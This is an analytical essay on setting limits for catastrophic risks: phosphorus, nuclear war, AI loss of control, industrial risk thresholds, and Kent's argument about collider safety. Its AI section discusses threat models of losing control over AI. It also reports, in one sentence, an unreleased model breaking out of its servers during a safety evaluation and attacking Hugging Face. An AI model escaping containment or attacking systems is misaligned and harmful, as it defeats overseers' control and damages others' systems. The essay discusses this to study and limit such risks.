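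*Ocean deoxygenation, the global phosphorus cycle* (Watson, Lenton and Mills, 2017) uses a simple model of how phosphorus could deplete the ocean's oxygen. Phosphorus feeds algae, and microbes use up oxygen as they break down the dead material that sinks. Once the water near the seabed has little oxygen, the sediment releases more phosphorus, which feeds more algae. In the model, this loop depletes the ocean's oxygen when the flow of phosphorus into the sea stays above about 1.95 times its pre-industrial level. To restore the oxygen, people would have to bring the flow below about 1.75 times that level, so returning to just under 1.95 times would not be enough.

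People have roughly doubled the natural flow of phosphorus into the sea, which in the model would eventually tip the ocean. But even at two and a half times the natural flow, the change takes about 100,000 years. In the most severe scenario, people mine twice the currently known phosphate resources over 1,000 years, all of the phosphorus reaches the sea, and a warmer climate doubles the natural release from rocks and soil for 50,000 years. The ocean then tips within 2,000 years and does not recover for nearly 100,000. If only a tenth of the mined phosphorus reaches the sea and natural release stays the same, the effect is minor. The model leaves out the ocean's geography and simplifies the shallow coastal seas, so these times are rough. Even so, people would have many generations to notice the problem and use less fertiliser.

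Phosphorus therefore meets the four conditions well, at least up to the tipping point, but its danger to humanity is the most doubtful of all the cases.

**Nuclear war.** Governments can count warheads, and scientists can estimate what a nuclear war would do to the climate. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight around the world. Baum cites a study that found a war between India and Pakistan would cut yields of major crops by 10 to 50%. Soot is therefore a possible control variable for the severity of a nuclear war, and a limit on arsenals could keep crop losses in the worst possible war below some level.

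The boundary for humanity would depend on how long people could replace the lost food. Baum gives an estimate that existing food stocks could feed the world for four to seven months. If harvests everywhere fell by 10% and governments shared the stocks perfectly, the stocks would cover the shortfall for roughly three to six years. If harvests fell by half, they would last only 8 to 14 months. People could also eat the crops now fed to livestock, which in normal times would supply enough calories for another four billion people. Preparation would move this boundary, as it would a Silicon Boundary, because a world with larger food reserves could survive a larger war.

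None of this measures the chance that a war starts. That chance depends on political crises, false alarms and the decisions of a few leaders, and it can rise within days while the number of warheads stays the same. Having fewer weapons would not necessarily make war less likely, and the decades without a nuclear war since 1945 do not show that the chance is low. Once a war begins, there is almost no time to retreat, because a missile can travel between continents in about half an hour.

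**Loss of control of AI.** Even the event lacks an agreed definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that existing definitions differ on whether people could regain control afterwards, so they proposed three degrees. A deviation causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to stop. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. To compare 12 scenarios from the literature, the researchers used economic damage as a proxy and placed the scenarios on arbitrary scales from 0 to 100. These scales can rank scenarios, but they can't serve as control variables because they describe the damage after control is lost.

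Stix and colleagues' account of how control might fail is more useful for setting a limit. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough resources, permissions and abilities to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend, or an ordinary malfunction, and it can be sudden. But the vulnerability can build up gradually as companies and governments give AI systems more access to power grids, military networks or their own development.

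People could in principle count some of this, such as how many systems can move money or change their own code without human approval. But they couldn't simply add up the permissions, because one in a critical place may matter more than a thousand elsewhere. Developers' existing limits are mostly based on what a model can do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes current thresholds for intolerable AI risk as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

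AI also has no stable baseline like the Holocene. Each year's systems are more capable and have more access than the last, so a year without a serious incident is little evidence that the next will be safe. Events can also move quickly. In July 2026, during what was meant to be a safety evaluation, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of the company's servers and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was far from a loss of control in the strict sense.

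Stix and colleagues argue that society is very unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever, because economic and military pressure will keep extending AI's access and nobody can rule out malfunctions. Their argument is theoretical, and they give no probability. It depends on the pressure continuing, which a limit on permissions would be intended to change.

### What carries over to sudden events

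For sudden catastrophes, the most useful part of the framework is setting limits short of the danger. These limits have to apply to the conditions that make the event possible, because the event gives little or no warning. Governments can cap arsenals before a crisis, and companies can withhold permissions from AI systems before a malfunction. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each system only the access its task requires.

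Baum and Handoh's acceptable probability also applies to other catastrophes, perhaps better than the fixed limit it replaced, because it doesn't require a pressure that rises smoothly towards a tipping point. A society could decide to accept no more than a certain chance of nuclear war per year, although it would have to estimate that chance mostly by judgement. Their boundary for humanity applies too, since food reserves and emergency plans reduce the harm from many kinds of disaster, including ones nobody has foreseen.

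Overshoot works differently, however. If people exceed the phosphorus boundary for ten years and then return below it, they have added almost nothing to the chance of an ocean without oxygen. Now suppose that a state of vulnerability to AI carries a 1% chance of a catastrophic trigger each year. After ten years, the chance that one has occurred is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096,

or nearly 10%. Leaving that state would lower the risk in later years, but people would already have run the earlier risk. For a slowly accumulating pressure, a limit can allow a brief excess as long as people correct it. For a sudden catastrophe, it has to hold the whole time.

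Measuring each year how far the world is from danger also does not work well for other catastrophes or for AI. A carbon dioxide concentration of 425 ppm means the world is further into the danger zone than it was at 400 ppm. No comparable measure exists for loss of control over AI, and the number of nuclear warheads can fall in a year when war becomes more likely.

Some critics reject the comparison altogether. In *Frontier Panic*, the geographer Wakefield (2026) argues that AI safety has inherited from climate politics the image of a line guarded by experts, with catastrophe beyond it. Wakefield thinks that guardrails set too early will prevent the experiments that produce new technology and culture. The objection has some force against Silicon Boundaries, which so far have no numbers and cover everything from screen time to autonomous weapons. But experimenting freely is a good policy only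 where people can recover from failure. Wakefield's model is the American frontier, where the country survived failed settlements, but a strict loss of control would leave nobody to try again.

### Limits on AI and limits on its environmental effects

Silicon Boundaries puts loss of control in the same framework as the electricity and water that data centres use, but they need different limits. Limits on AI itself restrict what a system can do or what people let it do, while limits on its environmental effects restrict emissions, water use and mining, whatever the system does. A model that runs entirely on clean power could still help someone build a weapon, and a harmless chatbot with a billion users could strain a town's water supply.

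Planetary boundaries apply directly to AI's environmental effects. A tonne of carbon dioxide from a data centre warms the planet as much as a tonne from a steelworks, so the climate boundary already covers it. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, recommends treating AI as infrastructure that affects the whole planet and keeping its development within planetary boundaries. The Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *New White Paper Calls on AI Hyperscalers to Align with Planetary Limits* (2026) makes a similar demand of the companies that run the largest data centres.

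Thomä and Caldecott expect digital services to add less than 0.1°C to global warming, but they warn that local effects on water, pollution and electricity prices may be significant. A global limit could easily miss these local effects. For example, a data centre that drained one town's reservoir would hardly change the global measure of fresh water.

AI's environmental effects also include those of its uses. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, gives the example of self-driving cars. Better fuel economy cuts their emissions on the road by 21% on average. But easier travel encourages longer trips, and once manufacturing and the extra driving are included, self-driving electric cars may emit about 8% more than ordinary electric ones. A limit would have to apply to total emissions, rather than emissions per mile, to capture this increase.

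Progress on one kind of limit can make the other harder to keep. A more efficient chip reduces the electricity and cooling water that each calculation needs, which helps the environment if the number of calculations stays the same. It also lets a developer train a more capable model with the same power supply.

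## Limits on probability in nuclear power, aviation and other industries

Planetary boundaries limit pressures that build up over years. A nuclear reactor or an airliner can fail on any day without a measurable build-up, so regulators in these industries limit the probability of harm itself. Such a limit, called a risk threshold, combines a probability with a severity of harm, for example a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that a plant kills any one person living nearby.

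### Three bands and one in a billion

HSE drew up its three-band scheme for nuclear power in 1988 and extended it to all industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The unacceptable band starts at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public near a large plant. The tolerable band, where risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), runs from these limits down to the broadly acceptable level of 1 in a million.

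The upper limit exists mainly for fairness, because nobody should have to bear a higher risk, however much others gain. In the middle band, the law requires operators to weigh costs against benefits, but with a bias towards safety. Suppose that 1,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of dying in an accident there. A new filter would halve the risk, which would prevent one death over 20 years on average. HSE valued the prevention of a death at about £1 million in 2001, so a filter that cost £1.5 million would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the operator has to buy the filter unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The closer a risk is to the upper limit, the more HSE expects operators to spend relative to the benefit.

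In practice, industries reduce risks mainly because they must make them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), since the upper limits "rarely bite", as HSE puts it. British construction workers had a 1 in 21,438 risk of death at work in 1999–2000, less than a twentieth of what the limit allows.

The US Federal Aviation Administration requires any failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and land safely to be "extremely improbable", which its guidance defines as about one in a billion per flight-hour. This hourly limit has to be converted before it can be compared with an annual limit such as one in a million. For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, it allows each such failure a probability of 3 in a million a year. If a hundred different failures could each bring the aircraft down, and each were exactly at the limit, the total probability would be about 1 in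 3,300 a year.

### How regulators chose the figures

HSE began with risks that people already run. The table sets its limits beside the everyday risks it used for comparison.

| Risk of death per year | Limit or benchmark | Everyday comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | None | Five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend |
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for workers | High-risk groups in industries such as mining |
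| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for the public | Traffic accidents |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear stations | Accidents at work in the safest parts of industry |
| 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | Electrocution at home |
| 1 in 10 million | None | Lightning |

HSE based the limit for workers on the risks they already faced. It found that a risk of 1 in 1,000 was about the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted, and that only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. It reasoned that the public should face at most a tenth of that risk. For the lowest band, it looked for a risk that doesn't lead people to change their behaviour.

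These comparisons show what risks people live with, which may differ from what they would agree to. Drivers benefit from taking a risk and have some control over it, whereas people living near a plant may have neither the benefit nor the control. Public consultation was supposed to show what people would agree to. HSE wrote its nuclear guidelines because Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended in 1986 that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. Only 24 organisations and individuals had commented on the 1988 version by that July, according to Hansard (1988), the record of parliamentary proceedings. A later inquiry, into a reactor at Hinkley Point, had more effect. Its inspector, Michael Barnes, proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public, and HSE adopted this as the benchmark for new stations because they could broadly achieve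 it.

Public concern can also lead to stricter regulation than the death rate alone would suggest. In 1993, four young people died while canoeing in Lyme Bay. Adventure activities had a low death rate, but after a consultation Britain began to license the companies that provide them, a measure it normally reserves for work such as making explosives.

The limits also depend on cost. HSE is stricter about new housing beside a chemical plant than about houses already there, because refusing planning permission is cheap compared with altering an existing site. Cost is also a reason to set limits on a new technology before people have invested heavily in it.

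The aviation figure also started from past performance. Records suggested that serious accidents happened about once per million flight-hours, and that failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which allowed one accident from system failures per ten million flight-hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them. This limited each failure to one in a billion per flight-hour.

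### When a limit keeps getting stricter

A limit based on past performance tends to tighten as performance improves, and British nuclear regulation is now in dispute over this. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million risk of death at a plant's fence, but inspectors can measure radiation. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE, therefore converts the risk into a dose. It assumes that the chance of fatal cancer rises in proportion to the dose, by 5% per sievert, with no dose entirely safe. The broadly acceptable dose per year is then

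0.000001 / 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts.

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. A transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 millisieverts. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) cites these figures to argue that the target is far too strict and raises costs without a meaningful benefit to health. Defenders of the target reply that it only marks the point at which inspectors stop asking for improvements, but the taskforce found that regulators and companies both treat it as a goal. The taskforce also points out that the regulator lowered its dose targets in 2006 because doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the harm from radiation had hardly changed.

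In July 2026, ONR (2026) proposed to raise the figure for people off the site to 0.1 millisieverts and to stop calling it a target. By the same arithmetic, this dose carries a risk of 5 in a million a year, five times HSE's broadly acceptable level. ONR justified the change by the doses people might receive around nuclear sites, how accurately those doses can be measured, and what the law requires of operators. The change may be sensible, but ONR did not cite a new estimate of the harm, so it is a decision about how much risk deserves attention.

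The taskforce wants the government to make that decision because it depends on how society values the benefits and risks of nuclear power. The government appointed an expert panel to examine the question and report by June 2026, according to *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith. ONR was still waiting for the panel's findings in late July. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some of the promised clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

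The American Nuclear Regulatory Commission went further in July 2026, when it proposed abolishing the rule that doses be "as low as reasonably achievable", the American counterpart of ALARP. The maximum doses would stay the same, but a "graded approach" would replace the duty to go lower (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding safety practice*). The health physicist Emily Caffrey said the old principle was a fair idea but had forced companies into ever stricter measures (Brumfiel 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*). Much depends on what the graded approach requires, because the maximum doses alone are fairly loose. The public limit of 1 millisievert a year corresponds to a risk of 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times the broadly acceptable level.

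### Limits for one person and limits for society

A limit on individual risk has to specify whose risk it covers. The chance of dying while hang-gliding might be 1 in 20 million a year averaged over the whole British population, but that average greatly understates the risk to people who hang-glide. For industrial plants, HSE calculates the risk to a hypothetical person who lives at a certain distance from the plant or has certain habits.

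Limits on individual risk can still fail to account for large accidents. For example, a supermarket near a chemical works might be on a site where a resident would face a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. Each shopper's risk is tiny because they spend so little time there. But the shop is full of people all day, so a major accident would harm many of them at once. Regulators therefore also consider societal risk, which covers the harm to everyone together.

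HSE mostly counts deaths, because it has no agreed way to value all the consequences of an accident, which include abandoned land, lost electricity and political upheaval. Ideally, it would weight each consequence by its probability and add them up. Its 1988 limit for a whole programme of reactors was one considerable accident in 10,000 years.

An F-N curve shows the full range of possible accidents. For each number of deaths N, it gives F, the expected number of accidents per year that kill N or more people. HSE's figures from 1992, for example, put chemical accidents with 100 or more deaths at about one every four years worldwide, so the curve passes through F = 0.25 at N = 100. A regulator can draw a limit line on the same graph and require a plant's curve to stay below it. The usual form of the line is

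F(N) ≤ C / N^a,

where C sets the height of the line and the exponent a sets how steeply it falls.

With a = 1, an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. At a plant exactly on the line, accidents that kill 50 to 500 people would cause as many deaths per year, on average, as accidents that kill 5,000 to 50,000. A British advisory committee used this exponent in 1991 for the transport of dangerous substances, and HSE says that using it makes no specific adjustment for aversion to large accidents. Dutch guidance on hazardous installations has used a = 2, which means an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times as rare.

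The case for a higher exponent is that a large accident does harm beyond the deaths it causes. HSE observes that the public takes one accident with many deaths more seriously than the same number of separate deaths, partly because a disaster also causes disruption and raises questions about who was responsible. One objection is that each death is as great a loss to the victim and their family however many others die. Another is that spending heavily to prevent rare disasters can leave less money for preventing common accidents that kill more people in total.

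Under HSE's limit for a single major industrial activity, an accident that kills 50 or more people should happen at most once in 5,000 years. The limit comes from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the study, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after safety improvements. The limit therefore rests on a single political decision about one site. The interpretation of that decision has also changed, since HSE's 1992 document put the just-tolerable risk at Canvey at 500 deaths for the same frequency.

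British regulators also enforce societal limits less firmly than individual ones. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical sites, inspectors do not compel a company to reduce a risk on purely societal grounds, but ask it to make cheap improvements voluntarily. Societal risk still affects how much a company must spend. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that judgements of whether a safety measure's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit should take account of the possibility of many people dying at once.

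### Extending the line to everyone on Earth

The Canvey line can be extended, as arithmetic, to an accident that kills all 8 billion people. With a = 1, the limit of 50 deaths once in 5,000 years gives C = 50 / 5,000 = 0.01, and so

F = 0.01 / (8 × 10⁹) = 1.25 × 10⁻¹²,

or 1.25 in a trillion a year. With a = 2, C is 50² / 5,000 = 0.5, and

F = 0.5 / (8 × 10⁹)² ≈ 8 × 10⁻²¹,

or about 8 in a thousand billion billion a year. The second limit is 160 million times stricter than the first, a difference of eight orders of magnitude, although both lines agree exactly about an accident with 50 deaths.

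Using HSE's older Canvey point changes the answer much less:

| Starting point, once in 5,000 years | Limit for 8 billion deaths, a = 1 | Limit for 8 billion deaths, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more deaths | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² a year | 7.8 × 10⁻²¹ a year |
| 500 or more deaths | 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹ a year | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ a year |

An industrial standard therefore can't provide a limit on the risk of human extinction until someone decides how much worse one huge accident is than many small ones. That decision has little effect on the limit for accidents that kill around 50 people, which regulators have experience with, but it almost entirely determines the limit for one that would kill 8 billion. The physicist Adrian Kent has used the rules on radiation to make a related argument about extinction.

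HSE warns that its F-N line applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The line also counts only the deaths of people now alive, so it leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent. However steep the line is, it always allows some probability of the worst accident, so it cannot represent a complete refusal to accept a risk. Yet HSE accepts that society may refuse some risks, "however small the likelihood", because their consequences are too extreme.

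### What these industries know about failure

Experience alone could never confirm that an activity meets a limit of 1.25 in a trillion a year, because a regulator would need about 2.4 trillion years without the accident to be 95% confident. Even confirming aviation's limit this way would take about 3 billion flight-hours without a particular failure, or 60 years for a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year.

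Engineers reach such small probabilities by combining larger ones that they can measure. If a safety system fails on 1 in 1,000 of the occasions when it is needed, and an independent backup is equally reliable, both should fail on only 1 in a million. But the two may share a weakness. If 1% of each system's failures have a cause that disables both, they will fail together on about 1 in 90,000 occasions, about eleven times as often. Using different designs helps, though HSE cites experiments in which programmers who worked independently on the same problem sometimes made similar mistakes.

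People can also disable several safety systems at once, as the operators at Chernobyl did. HSE had too few cases of serious misunderstanding by operators to predict how often it would happen at a particular plant. In 1988 it calculated that the chance of plant failures causing an uncontrolled release was about 1 in a million a year, then widened the estimate to between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 to allow for what it could not quantify. The upper estimate was ten times the calculated figure, even though the industry had good records and decades of practice.

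Nuclear engineers at least understand how an accident would harm people. They can estimate how much radioactive material would escape, where the wind would carry it, what dose people would receive and how many cancers would follow. Operators also have time to respond, because the automatic systems in modern reactors need no human action for the first half hour after a shutdown.

The harm in the worst cases is also limited. An air crash can kill the people on board and some on the ground. The worst accident in Western Europe between the Second World War and 1992 was the overflow of a dam in northern Italy in 1963, which killed more than 2,000 people. A reactor accident can spread harm much further, but the one HSE chose to compare with Canvey would eventually kill 100 to 1,000 people.

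Nobody has comparable knowledge of how an engineered pathogen or an advanced AI system might cause a global catastrophe, although some proposals for limits on AI borrow industrial figures. There are no past cases from which to estimate a rate, the chain of events is uncertain, and the worst case may be human extinction. For poorly understood hazards, HSE relies less on a calculated probability and requires stricter measures as uncertainty grows, particularly where harm could be irreversible or affect future generations. It considers a ban where the benefits cannot justify the risk.

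## How improbable must a global catastrophe be?

Physicists have had to decide at least twice what chance of killing everyone on Earth to allow, before the first atomic bomb test in 1945 and before a new particle collider began running in New York State in 2000. Regulators of chemical plants and airliners have never faced that decision. After the second case, the Cambridge physicist Kent asked in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) how improbable a catastrophe has to be before an experiment may go ahead. Kent found no serious earlier attempt to answer this and derived a limit from Britain's rules on radioactive waste.

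### Compton's three in a million

Scientists developing the atomic bomb at Los Alamos worried that an explosion might start a chain reaction that would consume the atmosphere or the oceans. Emil Konopinski and two colleagues concluded from well-established physics that it was unreasonable to expect such a reaction. They did not calculate its probability, but they mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in a more complicated way than they had allowed for, and they recommended further work.

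In a 1959 magazine interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of a global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would produce such a figure, and in 2000 asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the original problem. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

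The figure is therefore useless as an estimate, but it is evidence of the risk that one decision-maker would accept. Compton never corrected Buck's account, so Kent infers that Compton considered a real risk of three in a million just about acceptable in wartime. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk was equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths. The magazine's readers don't seem to have objected.

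### The Brookhaven collider

Brookhaven National Laboratory built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) to smash gold nuclei together at record energies. In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter asking whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but raised the possibility of another dangerous object, a strangelet, though he thought a strangelet disaster "not plausible". Questions about the collider's safety still multiplied in the press, and the laboratory's director soon asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009) by the legal scholar Johnson. Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that the panel concluded that theory "firmly excluded" a catastrophe and that observations could "decisively rule out" a dangerous strangelet.

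Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet would also contain strange quarks. If it had a negative charge, it would attract nuclei, absorb them and keep growing. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), Dar, De Rújula and Heinz describe the worst case, in which the whole Earth becomes a ball about 100 metres in radius. This would require strange matter to be stable, small lumps of it to last long enough to do harm, the collider to be able to make them, and their charge to be negative. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the Brookhaven panel (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues) gave reasons to think each of these conditions unlikely.

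Both groups also wanted evidence from nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions for billions of years. If these had produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon would have turned into strange matter long ago. But a strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving so fast that it would probably break up, whereas in a collider two beams meet head-on and might leave a strangelet almost at rest.

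Dar and colleagues closed this gap by considering the rare cases in which two cosmic rays collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would collect in the gas that forms stars, and would eventually make the stars explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years, so the chance that any one collision makes a dangerous strangelet can be at most about 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year. Over its planned ten years, the chance of catastrophe is then at most

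10⁻¹⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ × 10 = 2 × 10⁻⁸,

or 2 in 100 million. The Brookhaven panel calculated its own bounds from the survival of the Moon, using more or less cautious assumptions about how strangelets form and move. The table multiplies each bound by the 6 billion people then alive.

| Basis of the bound | Highest chance of catastrophe in ten years | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Exploding stars (CERN's main bound) | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
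| The Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| The Moon, intermediate assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| The Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

The physicists presented these results as very reassuring. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent pointed out that their bound does not show this, because it allows a 63% chance that running RHIC for that long would destroy the Earth. In its first draft, the panel gave a weaker version of its most cautious bound, about 1 in 10,000, and described it as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

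After Kent's criticism, the panel tightened its calculations by a factor of ten and removed the reassuring comments. Its revised review leaves open what level of risk would be acceptable. Kent accepted the revision as a scientific correction but not as a political one. As Kent understood it, the US government had approved the experiments based partly on the first draft, and Brookhaven did not seek a new approval.

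### Upper bounds and estimates

The figure of 120 deaths is an upper bound, not a forecast. Suppose a doctor gives a drug to 100 patients and none of them has a certain side effect. The doctor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%, but it may well be zero. Similarly, the collider bounds are the highest risks that fit the observations, and Kent stresses that the actual risk is zero if current physics is correct.

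Kent's rule for using such a bound is to ask whether one would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high. If not, the case for safety needs other arguments. Jaffe and colleagues wrote that they relied on basic physics and did not regard the evidence from cosmic rays as central. They also argued that anyone willing to make bad enough assumptions can escape any bound. For example, if strangelets decayed after a small fraction of a second, those made in space would vanish before reaching a star, while one made at RHIC might still last long enough to do damage. But such an assumption removes evidence for safety without making a disaster more likely.

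That is a good reply to anyone who took 120 deaths as an estimate. It doesn't defend the original claim, which Kent attacked, that the bounds were enough on their own. Kent explicitly left open whether the theoretical arguments were enough.

In a note added in 2015, Kent suggested how good physicists might have made the mistake. On the panel's first, most cautious figures, if a catastrophe at RHIC were certain, cosmic rays would have produced at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon could not have survived that, so its survival seems to be overwhelming evidence of safety. But if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be only one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is very weak evidence against a risk of that size. Ruling out a risk with 95% confidence requires an expected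 number of three, which would make all the panel's bounds three times weaker.

The bounds also depend on theory more than they seem to. Dar and colleagues found that their safety margin was about 53,000 times smaller for ALICE, a planned experiment at CERN with much higher energies. The same arithmetic gives a bound of only about 1 in 1,000 over ten years, and Dar and colleagues advised finding a better one. They added that the margin improves by a factor of about 10¹¹ if collisions between iron nuclei, which are far more common in cosmic rays, make strangelets as readily as collisions between lead nuclei. That assumption could lower the bound to 1 in 100 trillion.

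### From radioactive waste to 10⁻¹⁵

Kent measures a risk by its expected deaths, the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. To defend this, Kent imagines that RHIC was certain to kill 120 members of the public, perhaps through radiation. No government would have approved it, and Kent guesses that most people would have accepted fewer than about ten deaths.

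Kent then assumes that N deaths are at least N times as bad for society as one death. People are also usually averse to risk, which is why they buy insurance even though the insurer expects to profit. Together, these principles imply that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as a certainty of killing 120.

The last premise comes from actual policy. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board advised on the disposal of solid nuclear waste, and Kent reads its rules as refusing a risk above 1 in a million a year of killing about five people. If killing everyone is worse in proportion to the number of deaths, the corresponding limit is

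10⁻⁶ × 5 / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ a year.

Kent rounds this to 10⁻¹⁵, one in a million billion, and says an acceptable risk should be well below it. Even the panel's best bound for RHIC, 2 × 10⁻¹² a year, is 2,000 times this figure.

Alvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's review, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. His reaction is understandable, because hardly anyone would worry about a 2 in 100 million chance of dying over ten years. Kent compares that chance to an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. But this only shows that each person could reasonably ignore the risk to themselves. Someone deciding for everyone has to consider the total, as with the supermarket beside the chemical works. Expected deaths remain a common measure. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) uses them to argue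 that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1% would be worthwhile, because it would save over eight million lives on average.

Proportionality is also hard to reject as a minimum, since rejecting it means holding that a death matters less when many other people die too. Some regulators are stricter than Kent. Dutch guidance on hazardous installations uses an exponent of 2, which gives a limit of about 7 × 10⁻²⁵ a year from the same starting point.

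Kent's use of the radiation rules is more doubtful. The Board set a cap of 1 in a million a year for rare natural events that could severely harm people near a waste site. But its cap for the whole site was 1 in 100,000, and 1 in a million was the level at which operators could stop looking for improvements. Using the higher cap would loosen Kent's limit to about 10⁻¹⁴.

A bigger difficulty is that the rules limit the risk to each person in the most exposed group, which may have anywhere from a few members to a few hundred, and the permitted risk doesn't fall as the group grows. A group of 300 would give a limit of 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ instead of 10⁻¹⁵. Applied unchanged to everyone on Earth, the Board's rule would allow a 1 in a million yearly chance of extinction, a billion times Kent's limit. Kent's limit is therefore strict mostly because he adds the principle of proportionality to the policy. Extending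 HSE's Canvey limit in proportion gives about 10⁻¹². Reasonable choices of industrial precedent can thus change the limit by a factor of a thousand or more, although all of these limits are far below any risk that people ordinarily think about.

### Counting future lives

So far the calculation counts only people who are alive now. Kent also makes a rough estimate of the lives that would never begin. If 10 billion people live at any one time, each lives for 100 years, and humanity lasts for the billion years that the Earth remains habitable, the number of future lives is

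10¹⁰ × 10⁹ / 10² = 10¹⁷.

This is 10 million times the present population, so the limit falls from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² a year. Kent calls the estimate crude. It leaves out migration to other planets, which would make the number larger.

Kent sees no good reason to value an unknown future person less than an unknown person alive today, but concedes that it is hard to say who loses if future people never exist. Another test is whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone and leaving the planet habitable. The number of immediate deaths is nearly the same, so anyone who answers yes must give great weight to the future. Kent doesn't know which answer most people would give, and thinks policy should follow the majority view.

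The assumption that humanity will survive for a billion years matters as much as the ethics. If humanity faced a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe every century, the risk Ord estimates for this century, it would last about 550 years on average. Future lives would number only about five times the present population, and counting them would tighten the limit by a similar factor. However, even a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity survives for a billion years adds 10¹⁴ expected lives, which brings the limit to about 10⁻¹⁹. The case for an extremely strict limit therefore remains fairly strong even if one is pessimistic about the future, provided one is willing to multiply small probabilities by enormous numbers.

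### Benefits, paralysis and asteroids

People who discussed the argument with Kent objected that it left out the benefits of taking a risk. Kent thought this partly fair. RHIC would advance basic science, and it had some small chance of leading to a discovery that saved many lives, though it might also lead to one that killed many people. Weighing such possibilities might show that a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ is too strict. But Brookhaven had claimed that the risk was negligible, and Kent argued that benefits could show only that a risk was justified.

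The thought experiment about 120 certain deaths already allows for RHIC's benefits, since the question is whether a government would approve the collider despite those deaths. Its conclusion doesn't apply to every project. Governments build motorways on which they expect more than 120 people to die, because millions need to travel. A limit that suits a physics experiment may be too strict for something the world urgently needs.

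Others feared that limits like these would stop most human activity. Kent replied that some industries already use 1 in a million as a risk limit, and that researchers could probably reduce the risk from a specific danger by many more orders of magnitude if they tried. At RHIC, they could have done more theoretical work and run cautious preliminary experiments first. Kent accepted that some interesting experiments might never take place, and would reconsider the policy if it proved impossible to apply.

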